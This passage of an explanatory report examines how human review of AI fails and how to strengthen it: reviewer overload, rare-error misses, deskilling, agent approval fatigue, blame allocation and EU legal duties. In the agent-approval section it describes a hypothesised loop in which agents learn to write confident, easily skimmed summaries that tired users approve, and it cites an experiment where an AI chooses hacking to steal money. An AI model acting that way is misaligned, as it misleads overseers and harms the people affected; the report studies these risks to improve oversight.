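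Supervisors face a related risk, because they often see only a condensed account of what their team did. *Designing for Oversight*, a February 2026 study by Narayanan and Feigh, investigated how dependence on AI and the abstraction of information affect human supervision of decision-making teams. Gaube and colleagues cite it in arguing that current AI needs new forms of oversight, but they do not describe its results. Dependence and abstraction are likely to be worse in combination, because the more a team depends on its AI, the more the organisation needs the supervisor to catch mistakes, and a condensed report gives her less evidence for catching them. She cannot tell from "Scan clear, both reviewers agree" whether either reviewer opened last year's images. She should be able to open the original evidence from the report, and should do so for a few cases each week even when nothing looks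 wrong.

### Unclear handovers

Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight is often spread over several roles. An operator may check single outputs, an expert may review the borderline ones, and developers may look for patterns over time. Even if each does a good job, a problem can persist when they don't share what they find. A radiologist who corrects the same false alarm every day protects her own patients, but the developers can't fix the fault if her corrections never reach them.

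AI makes it less clear who is responsible for a case, because software can alert several people at once. If a tool alerts both the radiologist and the emergency doctor to a possible bleed, each may assume the other is handling it. When a colleague phones instead, the person who answers knows the case is hers. The hospital can make responsibility clear again by having the alert name one person, who must accept it, and by sending it to someone else if she doesn't accept within a few minutes.

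Handover notes between shifts need similar care. An AI summary of the record will leave out any doubt that nobody wrote down. Suppose the day radiologist has asked for last year's scan because she suspects a bright patch is calcium rather than blood. If the AI's summary contains only "possible bleed, awaiting images", her night colleague won't know what to look for when the scan arrives. The person handing over should therefore add, in their own words, what they haven't yet checked and what would change their mind.

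A team lead can check handovers by picking ten open cases a week and asking two people involved in each, separately, who acts next and what still needs checking. If their answers differ, they understand the case differently, even if both have read the same summary.

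## Keeping review effective as volume grows and skills fade

A review process that catches most errors in its first month may catch far fewer two years later, even if nobody changes it. The AI may produce more work than reviewers have time to check. It may also improve, making errors so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. And reviewers who seldom judge a case without the AI may lose the ability to do so.

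### More output for the same reviewers

Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day for checking, or 1,800 minutes between them. With 90 items a day, they can spend 20 minutes on each. If AI doubles the output to 180 items, they can spend 10 minutes on each, or keep to 20 minutes and leave half the items unchecked.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI probably did not cause the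 whole increase. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

The company's total output grew 3.1 times because more developers were submitting work, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
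| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI reviewer checked it | 19% | 84% |
| It became part of the main code | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Based on these percentages, the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

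The changes also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. If the five reviewers in the example faced the same growth, their time per line would fall from 34 seconds to 10. A limit on the number of items per reviewer would not account for the added length.

Reviewers at the company do not seem to have reviewed AI's work less carefully than other work. For the same author in the same month, pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others, and they drew about 9% more comments. A shortage of time explains the drop in human review better than misplaced trust does. Part of the drop also came from the company's decision, late in the period, to let automated reviewers approve some changes on their own.

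The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so its volume of work may have grown unusually fast, but wider data show some of the same problems with review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so prolific contributors probably account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

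### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues looked for signs that the company was accepting worse code. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that became part of the main code, fell from 91% to 85%. They call this essentially flat, but it means the share left out rose from 9% to 15%. The data do not show whether reviewers rejected more changes or authors abandoned more. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

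A revert records an error only if somebody noticed it, traced it to a particular change and undid that change, so the number of reverts can stay the same while more errors get past review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain an error. Reviewers catch 30, and developers later notice and revert 10 of the remaining 20. A year later, 50 of 1,000 changes again contain an error, but reviewers are busier and catch only 20. Now 30 errors get past review, 50% more than before, but developers still notice and revert only 10 because fewer people have read the code.

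Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They checked whether, within two weeks, developers followed their AI-written changes with a bug fix more often than with a new feature, and found no significant difference. The test is coarse because it does not link a fix to the change that caused the fault.

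The flat revert rate is therefore evidence against a sudden increase in obvious faults, but it does not measure the share of errors that reviewers caught. To measure that, the company would need a set of changes with known errors.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people labelling data, who also raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. The mammogram comparison described earlier fits this pattern, since radiologists flagged far fewer of the same images in routine screening than in a set where half the cases showed cancer.

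Fewer false alarms along with more misses suggest that people raise their criterion and demand more evidence before they object. If a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total, her best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − q) / q] / d′,

where q is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong and d′ is her sensitivity. The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer whose sensitivity stays at 2.

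| AI's error rate | Wrong answers | Caught | Missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 46 | 54 | 16 |
| 5% | 50 | 16 | 34 | 6 |

Halving the AI's error rate reduces the number of errors that get through by only 37%, because the reviewer now misses 68% of the AI's errors instead of 54%. If her miss rate had doubled, just as many errors would have gotten through as before.

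This reviewer's total mistakes fall from 70 to 40, and she is right to object less often if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If a missed error does more harm, she should object more readily at both error rates, but she will still catch a smaller share when errors are rarer. It is uncertain how far real reviewers of AI behave like this, because the labelling experiments did not involve checking an AI's answers.

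Adding reviewers does not always help. In those experiments, combining several people's judgements usually reduced the share of targets missed, but not in one condition where only 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 57%. Letting any one of them stop a recommendation would cut that to 17%, but would cause more false alarms.

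### Working without the AI again

A reviewer needs some skill at the task to notice when the AI is wrong. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used the tool on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

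In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without the tool (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so other changes may have contributed to the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients also differed slightly between the periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted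 for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The results with the tool switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. If they had lost only the ability to work unaided, we would expect detection with the tool to have stayed at or above its old level. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that the patients or the workload also contributed.

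Even if AI did cause a drop in performance, the drop might come more from reduced effort than from lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor used to the tool may look less carefully on days without it, but recover quickly once it is gone for good.

A Norwegian trial supports that possibility. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar tool. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

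| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades after the tool is gone. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for these doctors is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, nearly as big a drop as in Poland. Pedersen's team describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result reassuring, but ordinary learning over three years could hide some loss.

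Budzyń and colleagues point out that a hospital may overestimate how much AI helps if it first tests its staff without the AI after months of routine use. In their second period, detection was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without. That looks like a benefit of about three points, but the doctors' detection rate had been higher than both figures before the AI was introduced.

In experiments on repeated use, habits form much faster than skills fade. In the Berlin experiment on shared monitoring, people with a partner checked slightly less as the 48 minutes went on. Spatola's research linked earlier reliance on AI to missing obvious errors later. Spatola adds that the ability to detect errors declines most when questioning the system is more trouble than checking seems to be worth. This applies to reviewers who have a long queue and a daily target.

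### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents often ask a person to approve steps such as editing files or making payments, so one task can produce dozens of small reviews. People get used to the requests and start approving them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, regard this approval fatigue as a core weakness.

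The same document cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, which suggest that experienced users more often let an agent act without asking for approval, but also interrupt it more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. A high approval rate would not prove fatigue either. Like an agreement rate, it does not show how many of the harmful requests people let through.

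Asking for approval more often can make review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewers who tire, not from an experiment with people. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter sends a reviewer the 50 that look riskiest, including eight of the harmful ones, and she catches 80% of those eight, or about six. If she had to review all 200 and tiredness cut her catch rate to 50%, she would catch five.

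Giving reviewers more time per request may not be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing faults that produced no visible error, and they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. The user has to pursue her own task, follow the agent's plan and judge each request, while the agent does the work that would have kept her skills fresh. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper gives reasons to expect this but does not show that it has happened.

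It is a position paper and includes no experiment. Its remedies draw on research into automation, human factors and cognitive science, most of it older than today's agents. Mitchell and colleagues identify two remedies as their own proposals. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is to track whether an agent's writing style changes as its user tires. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it. For instance, a reviewer could request extra evidence without reading it.

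Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow and authorise as they happen. That is a good reason to think adapting will be harder. But their evidence that people's abilities decline includes many self-reports and a small body of early studies, so it does not establish how much ability people lose or for how long.

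### Comparing the countermeasures

The studies above did not test the main countermeasures against one another, so the case for each is indirect.

| Countermeasure | Problem it addresses | Support for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on load | Too little time per item | Field data on overload, and a model | Work waits or goes unreviewed |
| Rotation | Fatigue and habit | Proposals based on other fields | More people to train |
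| Practice without AI | Loss of skill | Custom in aviation, mixed medical results | Slower work |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Rare errors and careless habits | Experiments on rarity and on feedback | Extra cases to review |

A cap has the most direct effect, because training can't help a reviewer who has no time to look. In the opening example, keeping 20 minutes per item limits the team to 90 items a day, and the organisation has to decide openly what happens to the other 90. It can delay them, hire reviewers, choose which cases people see, or look for an AI that needs less checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results from Chatrath and colleagues in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's results and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A cap is especially important where a few experts sign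 off everyone's work. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, and between working with and without the AI. But the Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating with unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

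Practice may work better when people learn how they did. The Straits Times column notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep their skills. A radiologist could likewise practice unaided on old scans with known diagnoses, which would give her immediate feedback without putting a patient at risk.

Seeded errors can increase the share of wrong answers a reviewer sees. In the example where the AI was wrong on 5% of 1,000 cases, adding 56 seeded errors would bring the rate back to about 10%. If the reviewer responded as she did when the AI was wrong that often, she would catch 23 of the 50 real errors instead of 16, but would reject about 11 more correct answers. Some evidence also supports feedback. In the chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave, feedback combined with payment roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and in the 2018 Berlin experiments,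 people who expected individual feedback did not reduce their effort when they shared a task.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seeded error should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. The pattern of misses can show which response is needed. If reviewers miss more at the end of a shift, they need breaks, and if they miss more on busy days, they need a lower cap. If they also do worse than they used to when reviewing old cases without the AI, they need practice. An organisation can make that last comparison only if it tested its reviewers before introducing the AI.

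## Assigning responsibility among reviewers, managers and developers

A reviewer who misses an error may be tired, overloaded or out of practice, and her manager can usually do more about that than she can. But her name is on the decision, so an angry customer or an investigator will go to her first.

Suppose a bank's model wrongly recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer signs the refusal. She could be "responsible" in four senses. Checking the recommendation was her task. She may also have been able to affect the outcome, if the file contained evidence of the mistake and she had the time to read it and the authority to overrule the model. People may blame her even if she couldn't have changed the outcome. And she may be legally liable, although an applicant's claim will usually be against the bank. These responsibilities often fall on different people. A developer who trained the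 model on poor data did a lot to cause the refusal, but he had no task in this case and the applicant may never hear of him.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes a responsibility as an obligation set in advance, and accountability as being prepared to explain one's actions to others. A bank can therefore hold the officer accountable by asking for her reasons before it decides whether she is to blame.

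### How people divide the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, with nothing to show which member had caused it. A random half read about a team of one person and an AI, and the rest read about a team of two people. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher numbers assigned more responsibility to the participant, if the story cast them as a team member, or otherwise to a particular employee.

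| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (experiment 1) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified finances (experiment 2) | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (experiment 2) | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Unaffordable loans (experiment 3) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (experiment 4) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
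| Discrimination (experiment 4) | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, the person got more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. The differences range from 7 to 13 points, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The paper reports one figure as both 64.6 and 65.6, but only 64.6 fits its other statistics. Serious and trivial mistakes produced similar results.

Participants also disagreed more about how to divide responsibility when the employee's partner was an AI. In the falsified-finances case, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI and 11 with a colleague. Most people seem to have split responsibility fairly evenly between two colleagues, but with an AI, some must have put nearly all of it on the employee and others much less.

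Nyilasy and colleagues think that people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of each team member's autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points (44%) of the 12.2-point difference. This evidence is limited because the researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have called the employee free because they had just blamed him. The researchers found no support for two other explanations. Working with an AI did not make people feel that their own worth was under threat, and although they credited the AI with less of a mind than a colleague, this did not predict how much responsibility they assigned.

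The researchers argue that participants had no good reason to divide responsibility unevenly. But participants may have assumed that an employee can overrule an AI but not a colleague of equal rank, which would justify assigning the employee more responsibility. Participants also could not use the scale to assign responsibility to the manager who designed the workflow or the company that built the model.

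In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read about a user, an AI system and money stolen from bank accounts by hacking. They varied who had chosen the goal of making money and who had chosen hacking as the means. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less.

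| | Blame for the AI (0 to 100) | Blame for the user (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute this to the AI's autonomy. But the user's conduct also changed, from ordering a crime in the first version to making an innocent request in the second. Between the second and third versions, the AI gained much more autonomy, yet the ratings hardly changed. People may simply have blamed whoever chose to commit the crime.

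People put more blame on the human in the lending experiments and more on the AI in most versions of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, but the setups differed. In the lending stories, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and the main comparison was between a person paired with an AI and a person paired with a colleague. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI had done, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI in the same position, which agrees with the lending experiments. Carro and Lagnado also found that adding a developer to the story made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. The blame a reviewer gets may therefore depend on who else the account of the accident mentions.

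### Using the AI as an excuse

The lending experiments suggest that "I only followed the advice" is a weaker excuse for a reviewer when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, because even people judging themselves accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) found a difference in the same direction when someone followed advice to act selfishly. On a scale where a higher score means more responsibility for the adviser, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The difference is tiny, and people did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human than for following an AI.

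People make these judgements after the event. During the work, an aid may make people feel less responsible, and Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that this could erode accountability. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. A reviewer may thus feel less responsible while she is deciding than others will consider her after something goes wrong.

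*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that people using a system far more capable than themselves may be right to feel that they contribute little, but outside observers, such as managers, may overrate that contribution. They may then hold the user responsible for a bad outcome even when trusting the system was the right choice. The paper suggests showing managers how much the person and the system each contribute to performance.

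### Whether accountability makes people check

Organisations often tell reviewers that they are accountable, hoping they will check more carefully. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable. Training had reduced only commission errors in Skitka's experiment with two-person crews.

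The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues replaced the student task with scenarios that trained pilots flew in airline-type cockpits. Holding some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because pilots already expect to answer for their flying.

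Telling people that the decision is theirs may not be enough. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which emphasising users' responsibility for the final decision did not help. It did help to give them something to check, such as information about the AI's error rates and biases, or several separate ratings of a candidate instead of one overall score.

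Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, including the players' scores. They did not differ significantly on how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the study's measure of accountability. The experiment provides only weak evidence because it had so many measures and so few people.

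In the longest test, which did not involve AI aids, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those who had to answer for whether their forecasts came true did better than those who had to answer only for their method. Earlier researchers had warned that accountability for outcomes harms judgement. But forecasters, unlike a loan officer whom the bank judges on one bad loan, make many predictions and learn how they turned out, so luck evens out and they can improve.

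These studies suggest that accountability is more likely to work when a reviewer expects someone to check the accuracy of many of her decisions. A review that Wilkins cites found the greatest benefits when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. If a manager has praised the model to the whole team, reviewers know that agreeing with it will be easiest to defend.

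### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, facing many alarms at once, thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the accident but kept the reactor running. Yet the Los Angeles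 Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission identified systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the public blamed them out of proportion to their control and so paid less attention to the designers, managers and regulators. After an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, she expected the same to happen with self-driving cars. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, later found that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing nothing about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The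 British sub-postmasters whom Kahn and colleagues describe are a worse case, because the courts convicted them over losses that existed only in the software.

Because Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, they show that a moral crumple zone can form but not how often one does. The experiments support a milder version. An AI partner moved only 7 to 13 points of responsibility towards the person, and in the first lending experiment participants still put slightly more than half on the AI. When the AI had plainly chosen to commit the crime, people blamed it more than its user. Elish's account fits best when the cause is unclear and the system's designers are out of sight. An organisation can change both conditions by keeping good records and investigating the system's design as well as the last decision.

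### Oversight rules that excuse bad systems

Elish is concerned with what happens after an accident. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticizes the rules that put a person in that position. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they commonly treat human oversight as enough to make a government's use of an algorithm acceptable. According to Green, most research shows that people cannot provide the oversight these rules require, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when the algorithm fails.

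Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. His proposal still allows both algorithms and human review, but he argues that adding a reviewer does not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights.

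The experiments in earlier sections support much of his first claim, but the law students in the court study caught most of their assistant's mistakes. It is therefore too broad to say that people cannot oversee algorithms. It is safer not to assume that they can until a test has shown it.

His second claim is harder to test. The documents show that lawmakers rely on human oversight to justify algorithms, but they don't show that agencies would have rejected those algorithms without the oversight rules. Some agencies might have used them with no human review. Finding out which outcome is more common would require comparing agencies with and without such rules.

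### A named reviewer with real power

A defender of human review can reply that these criticisms apply to token oversight. If the organisation names a competent person, gives her time and lets her overrule the AI, she still prevents some harm. Gaube and colleagues take a similar position, though they regard such oversight as only one layer of protection.

No field test seems to have examined this reply as a whole, but its parts have some support. Competence seems to matter, judging by the gap between the law students and the online workers in Xu's study. Individual feedback prevented social loafing in the Berlin experiments, so naming the person responsible probably helps too. Reviewers need the power to overrule the AI in order to correct it, but that power also allows new errors. In the British screening study, arbitrators overruled the AI on some women who did have cancer.

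The reply therefore addresses Green's objection only when an organisation has measured what its reviewers catch. It does not fully address Elish's, because naming a reviewer also gives everyone someone to blame. To avoid that, an organisation should hold the reviewer responsible for what she could have found with the evidence and time she had, and hold someone else responsible for making sure she had enough of both.

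### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts legal duties on companies and public bodies rather than on individual reviewers. Its two main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 14 mainly concerns design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

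- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these safeguards, because training about the bias only partly helped the students in Skitka's research and did not help professional aircrews. A provider could meet the awareness requirement by putting a warning on the screen. The ability to override and stop the system is a stronger safeguard, as long as the reviewer's employer lets her use it.

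Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and these areas cover many of the likely uses. The word "separately" suggests two independent judgements, but the article does not require the first person's verdict to be hidden from the second. A police force or company that wants the full benefit of the second check should hide it anyway.

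Article 26 lists the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also tell people when certain kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring, help make decisions about them. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

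None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products EU safety law already regulates.

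Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or the law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

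Much depends on whether a decision counts as "solely" automated. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, as reported by Spatola, argue that the line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally makes. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in the case of a woman whose bank had refused her a loan. She had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would deny making the decision and the bank could not explain the score.

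The SCHUFA judgment makes over-reliance a legal matter as well as a practical one, because a company can make an automated decision even when someone else signs the letter. But the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. To prove that its loan officers examined the files, a bank will need better evidence than an agreement rate. It could use the judgements officers recorded before seeing the score and their results on tests with deliberately inserted errors.

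### Dividing the duties at a bank

Suppose a bank buys a model that recommends approving or refusing large personal loans. Two loan officers review each application without seeing the model's answer or each other's. If both officers and the model agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a senior officer arbitrates. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs, of the system's behaviour over time, and of compliance with rules. Here, the loan officers and the senior officer oversee single outputs, and a manager oversees the system's behaviour over time.

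| Person | Checks | May overrule | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | The file, and whether the model's figures match the documents | Nobody, but an objection sends the case to arbitration | One case |
| Second reviewer | The file, and whether it contains facts the model lacks | Nobody, but an objection sends the case to arbitration | One case |
| Arbitrator | Disputed cases, reading the file before the three answers | The model and both reviewers | The model, for one type of loan |
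| Manager | Error rates, workloads and seeded errors | Nobody on a single case | The model, for all loans |
| Developer | Each new version, before release | Nobody | A faulty version |

Each reviewer has one check that nobody else makes, so neither can assume that the other has done it. The manager has no say in individual cases, because she sets the reviewers' targets and could otherwise press them to agree. Those targets also give her a reason to keep the model running, so a compliance officer outside her department should see the same figures and have the same power to stop the model. Stopping it would cause little disruption, because both reviewers already work without its answer.

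Now suppose that an update makes the model treat applicants who have just changed jobs as unemployed. Over three weeks it wrongly recommends refusing 60 people. For 45 of them, the file contains a payslip from the new employer, and for the other 15 it contains nothing that would reveal the mistake. In six of the 45 cases, both reviewers overlook the payslip. The other 39 go to the arbitrator, who corrects 35 and wrongly upholds four refusals. Including the 15 whose files didn't reveal the mistake, the bank turns away 25 people it should have accepted.

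The manager had a warning in the first week of the new version, when the bank had 23 arbitrations instead of its usual ten. The bank's written rule required her to suspend the model if the weekly number passed 20, but she waited two more weeks. If the wrong refusals were spread evenly over the period, suspending the model on time would have prevented about 17 of them.

| Person | Wrong refusals they could have prevented |
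|---|---|
| Developer, by testing the update | 25 |
| Manager, by following the rule | About 17 |
| The two reviewers, by reading the payslip | 6 |
| Arbitrator, by reading the payslip | 4 |

The numbers add up to more than 25 because several people could have prevented the same refusal. A scale that makes people divide 100 points between an employee and an AI cannot show this overlap. Asking the reviewers about the 15 cases in which the file contained nothing for them to find would also be unfair. Those cases need a different safeguard, such as contacting a few refused applicants each week to ask whether any documents are missing.

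The bank is responsible to the 25 applicants for the whole outcome. It can pursue the developer under their contract, but it cannot avoid its responsibility to an applicant by blaming the model or the officer who signed. Within the bank, the reviewers must explain why they missed the payslips, the arbitrator why she upheld four refusals, and the manager why she waited. If the reviewers were handling twice their normal number of files that week, the manager must explain that too. An applicant who contests a refusal should get a decision from a senior officer who had no part in the first one and can reverse it.
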